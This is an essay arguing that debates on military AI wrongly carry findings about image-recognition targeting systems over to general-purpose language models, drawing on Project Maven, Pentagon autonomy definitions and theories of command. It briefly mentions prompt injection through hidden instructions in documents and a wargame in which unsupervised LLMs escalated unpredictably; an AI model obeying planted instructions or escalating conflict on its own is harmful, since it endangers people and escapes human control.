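# How debates about military AI confuse targeting systems with general AI

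## Two kinds of system that are both called military AI

Military AI, in the broad sense, is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use. It includes software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs, as well as large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which a staff officer can ask to summarise reports, draft a plan or write a program. People who argue about military AI often have only one of these systems in mind but apply their conclusions to both. For example, the claim that military AI can do only one job is true of the launcher-finding software but not of the language model.

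*Perception-and-targeting AI* means systems that detect, classify and track objects in sensor data, or guide a weapon to them. A *general-purpose model* is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, such as writing, coding, analysis and planning. Large language models (LLMs) are general-purpose models trained mainly to predict text, and many can now also read images and operate other software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Finer divisions are possible. For example, *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), an article on military systems, argues for judging each system instead of AI as a whole, and distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. Two categories are still enough to explain why many statements about "AI" fail, because engineers build the two kinds differently and they go wrong in different ways.

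### From photograph to proposed target

Suppose an army wants to find mobile missile launchers in a large stretch of countryside. Satellites and drones collect photographs, video, infrared images, and radar returns. The resolution and angle of this data, and the weather, limit how well every later step can work.

Long before the search begins, engineers gather thousands of similar images in which people have drawn a box around every launcher and labelled it. They need pictures of launchers in snow and half behind buildings, and of the fuel tankers and cranes that resemble launchers from above. They run these images through a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the network's boxes and labels closely match the human ones. The finished network is the detector, and it has categories only for the kinds of object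 in its training set. It may give a new launcher with a different shape a low score or the wrong label, and someone must then collect more images and train the network again.

Given a new photograph, the detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Boxes scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time only if somebody has checked the scores against real results and corrected them. The operators choose a threshold, say 0.6, and every box above it becomes an alert.

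Tracking software then links the alerts from one video frame to the next, so that a lorry crossing 300 frames counts as one object with a path and a speed. The next step, fusion, compares the track with other sources, such as intercepted radio signals, radar or an informant's report. If the evidence agrees, the system adds the object to a list of proposed targets, with its position and type, in a step called nomination. A person in a command post reviews the entry and decides whether to attack.

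Bradley Boyd once directed the development of AI for combat at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his essay for *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (2025), by Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, he traces almost every military AI system back to this ability to recognise targets. His examples are the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, and Gospel, the Israeli army's software for listing targets.

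The chain is shorter on a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described it in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area and dives on what it finds, turns on its seeker and runs one image after another through a classifier trained on, for example, Russian tanks. When an image matches, the munition attacks without anyone comparing the match with other sources.

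### Counting a detector's mistakes

A false positive is an alert on something that is not a launcher, and a miss is a launcher that raises no alert. Two ratios summarise these errors. *Recall* is the share of launchers that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of its alerts that are on launchers.

Suppose the area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

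| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

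Precision is low mostly because launchers are rare. In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would raise 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be correct. A commander can therefore infer little from the detector's precision on a test range full of launchers about its precision in countryside with almost none.

Operators can raise the threshold. If that cut recall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, they would get 70 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, a precision of 58%, but they would miss 30 launchers instead of 10. They can instead use fusion, which combines data from more than one sensor. A second sensor with the same error rates, applied to the 585 alerts, would confirm 81 launchers and about 25 other objects, raising precision to 77%. This calculation holds only if the two sensors make errors independently,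 and a good decoy, with the right shape and radar reflection, can fool both.

These calculations all require a fixed set of objects, each with one correct label. There is no such set for judging a plan to resupply a brigade. Several plans may be good, and officers may disagree about which is best. One false assumption about a bridge can ruin an otherwise correct plan, while twenty small errors may do no harm. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole that nobody thought to test for. Neither task has a single setting comparable to the detector's threshold, which trades missed launchers against false alarms.

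Counting steps does not make the method work. A model that got each of fifty steps right 98% of the time, independently, and never repaired a mistake would finish without error in about 36% of attempts. But a model that runs its own program and sees it crash can often fix the fault, and then the 36% is wrong too. Precision and recall apply to a general-purpose model only when someone gives it a sorting job, such as looking at the 10,000 objects one at a time and saying whether each is a launcher.

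### General-purpose models

Developers make a general-purpose model by training a very large network on text, computer code and often images, mostly by having it predict the next fragment of a document. They don't give it a list of target types. In later rounds, people and automatic graders rate its answers, and further training shifts it towards answers that follow instructions and solve problems. The user then sets the task in ordinary words. The same model can translate a captured document and then look for the fault in a logistics program, with no new training. Boyd attributes much of the power of LLMs to the fact that a person without technical expertise can question a complex model in natural language.

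Developers can also connect the model to tools, such as a database, a map or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. A system that repeats this in a loop, with the model choosing each step towards a goal, is called an *agent*. Boyd's military example is an agent that is ordered to establish air superiority, breaks the order into tasks and directs many other systems to complete them. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI that plans, tests and carries out actions in several steps, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Most staff will probably use AI for ordinary office work sooner than they use agents like these. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military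 Power*, mention the US plan to put commercial LLMs such as Grok on both classified and unclassified military networks.

Much military writing has no category for such models because it divides AI into *narrow AI*, built for one task or a small family of tasks, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). For example, *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) treats AGI as theoretical and classes all current and mature AI as narrow, meaning that it cannot apply what it has learned in a new domain without a good deal of human help. That description fits the launcher detector well but an LLM badly. An author who uses only these two categories must either group the LLM with the image recogniser or call it AGI.

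AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ. Madhavan and Sahu's definition requires intelligent behaviour "across multiple domains, akin to human cognitive abilities", which is looser because it doesn't specify how many domains. "General-purpose" describes only the range of a model's tasks, so a general-purpose model can attempt nearly everything and still do some tasks worse than a new recruit.

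### Hardware, failure and testing

| | Perception-and-targeting AI | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled images, radar returns or signals from chosen kinds of object | A huge mix of text, code and images, then ratings of the model's answers |
| Usual hardware | A small processor on the weapon, or servers if the images come from satellites | A data centre, which the user reaches over a network |
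| Output | Boxes, labels, scores and tracks | Text, programs, plans, commands to other software |
| Typical failure | Missed and false targets, above all in unfamiliar surroundings | Invented facts, bad reasoning, a wrong action in the middle of a long task |
| Testing | Error counts on labelled images and in field trials | Sets of tasks, expert grading, deliberate attempts to cause failures |

Targeting systems and general-purpose models run on different hardware for practical reasons. A drone's processor shares a battery with the motors, and it has to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Ojha (2026) names the Nvidia Jetson Xavier, Intel Movidius and Qualcomm Snapdragon among the small processors used in drones and military sensors. A detector for a few types of vehicle fits on a chip of that class, while the largest general-purpose models need racks of specialised processors.

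Horowitz argues in his interview with Schneider that a weapon that must choose targets while out of contact with humans will generally have no data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud cannot control it, although the same model can help plan the operation. He is right to limit this argument to present technology, because smaller general-purpose models already run on laptops and phones. The argument also covers only weapons that are out of contact. A gun on a ship can choose its own targets while the crew watches, using the ship's power supply and computers.

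*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives failure scenarios for both kinds of system. In one, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a less obvious one, engineers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. It then does poorly in the tropics because the adjustments have fitted it too closely to the European tests. For generative models in command posts, the paper's concerns are invented facts, misplaced confidence and people's readiness to trust an answer because it is fluent. Operators can also trust a detector too much, but for other reasons, since its output is a box on a photograph rather than fluent text.

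Even a careful account can confuse the two kinds. Boyd writes that traditional software returns the same output every time if given the same input a hundred times, and that no kind of fielded AI does. Most LLMs do vary in this way because they choose their words partly at random, but an ordinary detector, once trained, gives the same boxes and scores for the same image, apart from tiny numerical differences. Horowitz accordingly uses the term "deterministic algorithm" when he describes the tank-seeking munition. Boyd is right that a detector's answer is only probably correct, but a tester can reproduce an error by replaying the image that caused it, which makes the fault much easier to study.

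The rules for testing also suit detectors better than general-purpose models. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It repeats a departmental principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. A launcher detector's uses can be defined by listing the vehicles, sensors and terrain involved. A general-purpose model is valuable because users keep finding new uses for it, and a good result in translation is weak evidence of how well it plans. Horowitz thinks LLMs are not ready for autonomous weapons, partly because it is hard to work out how to test them where safety is critical. The rules have a gap even for narrower systems. The directive calls for a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially,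 but Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that it gives no way to measure whether a model update is substantial.

### Autonomy without machine learning

The Department of Defense directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

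Ships have carried weapons that meet the definition since the 1980s. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles. If too many arrive at once, the operator switches on its automatic mode, and the gun selects and fires at them by fixed rules. Boyd adds the Patriot air-defence system and certain anti-ship mines, and remarks that none of these weapons contains AI in the modern sense. He also notes that none of them caused worldwide alarm, even after catastrophic mistakes. These weapons don't use machine learning, but whether their rules count as "AI" depends partly on the period. Madhavan and Sahu describe an older approach to AI, in which experts write "if-then" rules by hand, and they include missile guidance and autopilots in it.

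Radar-seeking missiles are nearly as old and somewhat harder to classify. A pilot fires one at an enemy radar he believes is a legitimate target. After some distance, the missile's seeker switches on, detects a radar and steers the missile into it without supervision. Horowitz counts this as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a target in mind. The Israeli Harpy also homes in on radar signals, but it loiters over an area and attacks the emitters it finds there. Just Security dates it to the early 1990s and considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put its deployment in the late 1980s and stress that its simple tracking makes it predictable.

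Because there is so little agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, opposite statements can both seem informed. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, while Horowitz counts about 40 militaries that have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The Research Service does not count weapons that a human supervises and can stop, such as the Phalanx, although the directive's own definition expressly includes supervised systems.

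A similar difference explains why two accounts of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, disagree. Just Security describes it as a weapon that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the V2U comes closest to full autonomy on board a drone, but that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous system. Its standard for full autonomy is a machine that takes a goal, plans a route, navigates without GPS, identifies the target and decides how to strike it. The Phalanx meets the Pentagon's standard but would not meet this one.

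Adding AI to a weapon does not by itself make it more autonomous. A Pentagon official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected some future autonomous weapons to contain no AI. Conversely, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, could carry out a whole mission alone, but Just Security reports that as of 2023 an operator still had to approve each attack. A change in the drone's settings and orders could make it an autonomous weapon without any change to the aircraft or its software.

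### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and formally leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and data-fusion platform. Palantir built it, and it grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone video. Horowitz describes it as a dashboard for senior commanders that combines classified and public information and may produce increasingly specific recommendations.

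The term "decision-support system" also describes a role without specifying the technology. In one such system, a detector may place the symbols on the commander's map, an LLM may summarise the reports beside it, and a third part may be an ordinary database. "The decision-support system made an error" could therefore mean a false positive, an invented sentence or an outdated address. The human decision may also involve little judgement, since a commander who has a few seconds for each entry may approve whatever the list contains. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two categories at each phase of the targeting process and examines how each affects the human role in decisions to use force.

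Some authors draw the boundary elsewhere. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover command software as well, once that software can select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use a broader category, "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", which includes any system that needs machine learning and contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force, even under human oversight. Their examples range from the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, to Defense Llama, a language model for military staff. There is a reason to include both, since bad advice can kill people just as a faulty seeker can. But the label classes both a drone's image classifier and a chatbot as weapons, even though testing whether they work would require treating them separately.

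## How "military AI" came to mean image recognition and weapons

The campaign against "killer robots" initially focused on what the weapons would do rather than on artificial intelligence. When a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, its coordinator, Human Rights Watch (2013), described weapons that would select and attack targets without any human intervention. It wanted a treaty to ban them and warned of a "robotic arms race". The launch statement never mentions AI, and the description would fit a weapon that follows fixed rules as well as one that contains a neural network.

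In July 2015, AI researchers linked military AI to weapons in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter opposed a "military AI arms race" and proposed to prevent it by banning offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking*, which also quotes the letter's prediction that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

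Such a ban would prevent an AI arms race only if the race were limited to weapons. Two countries could obey it and still compete to build the best AI for planning campaigns or breaking into networks. The wording did little harm in a letter about one class of weapon, but it used the name of the whole field for that class.

### Project Maven

Image recognition became the other standard example two years later. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted the department to integrate AI and machine learning "more effectively across operations", but the first task he set was much narrower. To support the war against ISIS, the team was to supply computer-vision algorithms that would detect and classify objects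 in drone video and alert analysts to them.

The analysts had far more video than they could watch. Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Much of the work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Within days of the memorandum, the trade publication Breaking Defense (2017) reassured readers that the project was "not SkyNet", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

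Maven began with six people, none of them an expert in AI, and cost about $70 million. Workers labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. The developers gave early versions of the software to analysts and corrected it in response to their complaints. The first algorithms reached analysts on real missions in early December 2017, little more than six months after the money arrived, whereas most defence purchases take years.

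Allen considered this "clear proof that existing AI technology is ready to revolutionize" many national security missions. But he reports that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. The department had chosen a task that suited the technology unusually well, so its success was weak evidence of how the technology would perform on less suitable tasks. Allen's claim is more convincing for the follow-up projects he had in mind, most of which would analyse other sensor data, such as satellite images, radar and intercepted signals.

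One of his practical lessons was that every AI successor to Maven in the department would need a plan for acquiring and labelling a large set of training data. This was sound advice for building detectors, and in 2017 hardly anyone could have noticed that it didn't apply to AI in general. But an office that wants a large language model to summarise documents doesn't need such a plan, because the task requires no new training.

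Maven was also large compared with the Pentagon's other AI work. The Department of Defense budget document *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* lists $221.2 million for it in fiscal year 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) puts all unclassified defence spending on AI that year at $927 million, across a reported 600 or more active projects, so Maven's budget was equal to about a quarter of the total. That total is uncertain because the Pentagon had no separate budget line for AI and much of the money was included in larger programmes. Even so, a writer who needed one example of military AI had good reason to choose Maven.

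### The protest at Google

Google supplied Maven with software and engineers. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 signatures, and *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) put the later total at about 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. In early June an executive reportedly told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and a week later the company published principles that ruled out technology that would "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

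The Google employees objected to any work for war, but other people treated the affair as part of the debate about autonomous weapons. Castelino, writing for the Arms Control Association, called Google's decision the latest chapter in the debate about "killer robots". *Google workers resign in protest* (Cuthbertson, 2018) called Maven an "autonomous weapons project" in its headline, although the software then labelled objects in video for human analysts and did not control any weapons.

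*Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made an argument for linking image recognition to weapons. More than 1,100 academics and researchers signed it. The signatories acknowledged that reports on Maven stressed the role of human analysts, but they expected commanders to reduce or drop human review after finding the algorithms reliable. They added that the Pentagon reportedly planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones, which would leave it "just a short step away" from drones that kill without supervision. Each stage of this argument is a checkable prediction, and the software is an object detector throughout. The newspaper headline presented the predicted outcome as already true in 2018.

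Google's pledge did not last, and later accounts have been imprecise about what it covered. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 paper by a Harvard study group, states that Google, Meta and OpenAI first banned military use of their models and have since removed the restriction. Google's 2018 principles excluded only weapons and certain other harmful uses, and the company said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in other ways. Describing those principles as a ban on military use equates military AI with weapons.

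### Definitions and examples in five texts

Five texts published between 2019 and 2025 show how writers on military AI combine a definition with examples. The earliest is the public summary of the Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), officials approved the classified version in June 2018 and released the summary the following February. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* and *Pentagon Outlines AI strategy*, a notice from the defence information service DSIAC, describe the summary's content. The other texts are the Congressional Research Service report, Bradley Boyd's essay for the Hoover Institution, the Belfer Center paper, and *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*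 (Acheson, 2025), a submission from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which has opposed war since 1915.

| Text | Meaning of "AI" | Main examples | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense strategy | Machine-driven learning and decision making, in the Center for Public Integrity's paraphrase | Warnings to crews about hidden dangers, prediction of mechanical failures, office work | The armed forces should adopt AI faster |
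| Congressional Research Service | No agreed definition, but all current systems are narrow | Maven first, then maintenance, cyber defence, faked video, command, vehicles and weapons | Most analysts expect AI to change warfare at least gradually |
| Boyd and colleagues (Boyd's essay) | The automation of human reasoning | Target recognition, drones, language models, agents | Fielded AI is unreliable outside narrow conditions, yet no military will give it up |
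| Belfer Center | Systems that do tasks which normally need human intelligence | Maven, Israeli targeting software, drones, wargames | States need rules covering all military AI |
| Acheson | Machine learning that adapts without explicit programming | Target identification, armed drones, chatbots | States should prohibit all military use of AI |

The Pentagon strategy's examples of AI are as broad as its definition and extend beyond drones. It predicted that AI would affect "every corner of the Department", including recruiting and healthcare. DSIAC's list of uses also includes routine administration.

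The Congressional Research Service lists almost as many uses, but most of its evidence of how AI fails comes from image recognition. Random distortion, invisible to a person, made one system label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Another recognised curtains by first looking for a bed, because most of the curtains in its training pictures hung in bedrooms. The exceptions include a program trained on formal writing such as Wikipedia, which could not interpret Twitter posts. The report also sets out three forecasts, in which AI has a minimal, an evolutionary or a revolutionary effect on combat. These are hard to judge because all three are about "AI" as a whole. Software that schedules aircraft repairs could have a small effect and software that runs a military campaign an enormous one, in which case every forecast would be partly right.

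The 2019 report's statement that all current systems were narrow fairly described what armed forces were using at the time. The claim covered only systems that existed then, so repeating it as a description of the models of 2026 misapplies it.

In his essay in the collection by Boyd and colleagues, Boyd distinguishes between recognising objects, discovering patterns in large data sets (where he places LLMs), learned behaviour such as steering around trees, and autonomous systems that combine several of these. But he then concludes that all fielded AI needs so much human control that it becomes more of a hindrance than a help, because its answers get worse as conditions depart from the training data and war is full of unfamiliar conditions. His evidence is that people still pilot the drones in Ukraine. A drone that needs constant watching does save its pilot little work, but a staff officer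 would review a draft plan whoever wrote it, so asking a language model for the draft may still save hours.

Ariel Conn, another contributor to the same collection, notes that armed forces use AI for logistics, navigation and personnel matters, and calls its use in weapons "the most debated" application. This is her impression rather than a count, but it deserves some weight because she has worked on the subject for years.

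The Belfer Center paper draws the clearest line between the two kinds of system. It contrasts foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, with AI trained for a single task such as image recognition. It traces foundation models to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. It then says that this development made it possible to process vast amounts of data quickly and accurately, which opened up new military applications. Its examples are the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, and Palantir's MetaConstellation. The paper does not say that any of the three contains a foundation model. Even if one of them used a transformer, that would not make it general-purpose, because engineers also build single-task image detectors from transformers.

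The study group's discussion of escalation again mixes the two kinds of AI. It argues that autonomous weapons cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, leaving people less time to think. A few sentences later, it supports this with a Stanford wargame in which LLMs acting without human supervision escalated unpredictably. Both dangers may be real, but a weapon that fires too fast and an LLM that recommends an attack need different remedies. A mandatory pause before firing would address the first problem but would not improve the LLM's advice.

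These texts illustrate how a broad definition and narrow examples can appear together, but they cannot show how common this is. Measuring that would require sorting a large sample of military AI literature by the kind of system each text uses as evidence, then counting the texts in each category. Researchers could also describe the same system to different groups as "AI", "software" or a "killer robot" and compare their judgements of it.

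### How a finding moves from one system to another

People usually make this mistake in three steps, each of which looks harmless. One of the experiments in the Congressional Research Service report can be the starting point.

1. Researchers stick a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and an image classifier for vehicles reads it as a speed-limit sign.
2. A writer summarises the experiment as showing that AI is easy to fool.
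3. A reader concludes that a language model which drafts supply plans must be easy to fool, and cites the stop sign.

The argument goes wrong by using "AI is easy to fool" in two senses. In the second step it means that some AI systems are easy to fool, which the experiment supports. The third step follows only if it means that all of them are, or at least this one. The change is hard to notice because people accept general statements that have many exceptions. For example, people reasonably say "mosquitoes carry malaria" although most mosquitoes don't.

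The conclusion in the third step may be true. People trick language models, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. But this is a different weakness from being fooled by tape on road signs, and retraining a model to ignore the tape would not make an army any safer from hidden instructions.

Readers can catch most cases by identifying the cause of a finding and checking whether the other kind of system shares it. If it does, the finding applies there too, though perhaps to a different degree. If it doesn't, the claim about the other system needs separate evidence. When nobody knows the cause, the question stays open. The cause may also be human behavior rather than software. The researchers who supported Google's staff expected commanders to stop checking a tool that had usually been right, which could happen with either kind of AI.

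### A claim about chatbots and targets

Acheson's submission argues in the opposite direction, from language models to targeting. The UN General Assembly had asked for views on military AI with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". In a section on AI hallucinations, or invented facts, Acheson cites a September 2024 press report on a government trial in which AI was worse than people at summarising information, and a journalist's fear of "frequently lying" chatbots near nuclear secrets. Acheson then quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who writes "false positives/confabulation" as though a detector's typical error and a chatbot's were the same. Immediately afterwards, Acheson concludes that AI systems cannot be relied upon to comply with the laws of war, and that one used to identify targets might pick out civilians.

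The claim is that AI summarises badly and so cannot be trusted to identify targets. A language model can summarise badly because it produces likely words one after another, and unless someone adds a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the original document. The summary can therefore read fluently but include a statement that is not in the document, or leave out the main point.

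A target detector only labels and scores what is in an image, so unlike the chatbot, it cannot invent an informant or misquote a report. Its mistakes come from lookalike objects or unfamiliar terrain, and a tester needs labelled images from the right area to measure how often they happen. The trial of summaries does not show whether the detector makes mistakes more or less often than the chatbot, and the detector could be far worse.

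The answer changes if the targeting office also uses a language model to condense informants' reports before anyone compares them with the images. The cause is then present in that step, so evidence about summaries is relevant to it. But a trial reported in 2024 tested a model that is now at least two years old, and language models have improved greatly since. The office would have to test its current model on the kind of reports it receives.

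Acheson also makes arguments that do not depend on chatbots. One is that incomplete or biased training data could lead a system to mistake civilians for targets, which applies directly to detectors. Another, which was about weapons from the start, comes from Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School, who argued in 2016 that recognising a surrendering soldier requires someone to interpret tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context. Her argument is strong against a classifier that can recognise only a few categories of object, and probably weaker against a general-purpose model that can interpret speech and video.

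## Theories of command built on narrow AI and applied to general AI

Command means deciding what an armed force should do and directing it to do so. Between 2020 and 2023, two pairs of scholars argued that AI would not take over command from people. Both pairs were writing about narrow AI and said so. Members of both pairs have since applied the same arguments to AI agents and AGI, but some steps in those arguments don't hold for these systems.

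### Cheaper prediction, costlier judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into four parts and treat machine learning as a technology that reduces the resources needed for only one of them, prediction. *Data* is information about the world. *Prediction* fills in missing information, which includes recognising a vehicle in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting where it will be tomorrow. *Judgment* determines the value of the possible outcomes, and *action* carries out the choice. Military writers know roughly the same cycle as the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act").

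Suppose a prediction from sensor data gives an 80% chance that a parked vehicle is a missile launcher. Whether to attack also depends on the value of destroying a launcher (B) and the harm of hitting a fuel tanker with a civilian driver instead (C). If p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, attacking is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). A commander who thinks the mistake is nine times as bad as the hit is good needs 90% certainty and holds fire, while one who thinks it is three times as bad needs 75% and attacks. A better sensor can change the probability estimate, but it can't determine the relative values of B and C.

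When a good gets cheaper, people buy more of whatever they use with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of cheap bread, which expands the market for butter. Similarly, an army whose software makes thousands of predictions a day needs more good data to feed the software and more people to decide which predictions matter.

If a commander can state in advance exactly when to act, that single judgment covers many cases. Software can apply the rule ten thousand times, and decisions move up to headquarters. Otherwise, somebody has to judge each case as it comes, and decisions move down to whoever is looking at the screen. Similarly, in medicine, some diagnoses lead to one standard treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

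How far machines can take over a task therefore depends on how much good data is available and how difficult the judgment is. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a military example for each combination of the two in a table.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work as a team: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

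The targeting case most resembles the launcher detector. The goal is clear, but with poor data an autonomous weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. In intelligence and planning, staff have masses of reports. These may stop being relevant when the mission changes, and a person has to notice when they do.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war, because poor data and difficult judgments are most likely during military operations. *Prediction and Judgment*, their 2022 article in *International Security*, reached the same conclusion. They also expect a clever enemy to respond by changing the problem that the software solves well. It might adopt tactics missing from the training data or spread disinformation.

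Part of their evidence for this is historical. Engines and guns automated action, and digital networks later automated much of data collection. Each time, the work shifted to other parts of the cycle, and headquarters grew. But each of those machines took over only one part and left judgment to people, so the history is weak evidence about a machine that can attempt all four parts.

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay were careful to attribute the excitement about AI to advances in machine learning and not to "progress toward automating or surpassing the human mind", which they identified with AGI. This distinction limits the scope of their theory, but it is easy to miss because the essay also calls AI a "general-purpose technology". Economists use that phrase for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. AI could be a general-purpose technology in this sense even if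 it consisted only of many separate detectors and scheduling programs, none of them a general-purpose model.

Language models are hard to place in this division between prediction and judgment. Developers train them to predict text, and Goldfarb and Lindsay already counted machine translation as prediction. But a model that predicts what a good staff officer would write also reproduces how the officer would weigh the options. If a user asks how much worse it is to hit the tanker than to miss the launcher, the model will produce a number and reasons, and it may predict the commander's own answer quite well. The argument that human judgment becomes more valuable as machine prediction becomes more available assumes that the machine supplies only prediction. If it also produces passable judgments at almost no cost, the value of human judgment could fall, at least for routine cases, and we can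 no longer use the theory to work out whether that value will rise or fall.

The division between plentiful and sparse data also becomes less clear. An army can be short of past examples to learn from, or short of facts about the present situation. A shortage of examples is a much smaller problem for a general-purpose model, which can do jobs that nobody trained it for, but a shortage of current facts is as serious as ever. If no sensor or informant has found the enemy's reserve brigade, a larger model can make a better guess about its position but can't look it up.

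### From a scope condition to a forecast

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, applied the theory to the causes of war. He used a standard model in which two states bargain over something such as territory. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so both should normally prefer some deal to war. They fight mainly because they are uncertain about each other's strength, costs or willingness to keep an agreement. AI could affect all of these in different directions, so Lindsay thinks its effect on war is indeterminate. Each side's demands depend on judgment. He calls deciding "what is worth killing and dying for" the pinnacle of strategic judgment and says AI cannot do it, though it may help evaluate intelligence and scenarios.

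One of his arguments applies to every kind of AI. A state that fights with machines puts fewer of its own people at risk. Its opponent cannot tell whether the state chose machines because they work best or because it is unwilling to suffer losses, and may attack civilians instead of the machines. This risk comes from the absence of soldiers in danger, so it would be the same whether the machines were simple drones or AGI.

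A year later, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) turned to AGI. He puts the chance that it will appear in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", for several reasons.

The first complaint, that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superhuman life, is fair. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) expects AGI within a decade and uses the term to mean superintelligence, a much higher standard than the usual one. Lindsay's own standard is a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas.

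He also points to the interests of the people who promote AGI. AI firms need investors to fund data centres, and Morgan Stanley expected cumulative American investment in them to reach $3 trillion by 2029. These firms may also benefit if safety rules keep out smaller competitors, and defence contractors can sell more by warning that China will develop AGI first.

Lindsay takes his philosophical objection from John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of LLMs, which will argue either side of a question on request and cannot make real moral or institutional commitments, while people in war are prepared to kill and die. He also argues that in the decision cycle, sensors can observe, automated weapons can act and machine learning can predict, but judgment is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze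 Age.

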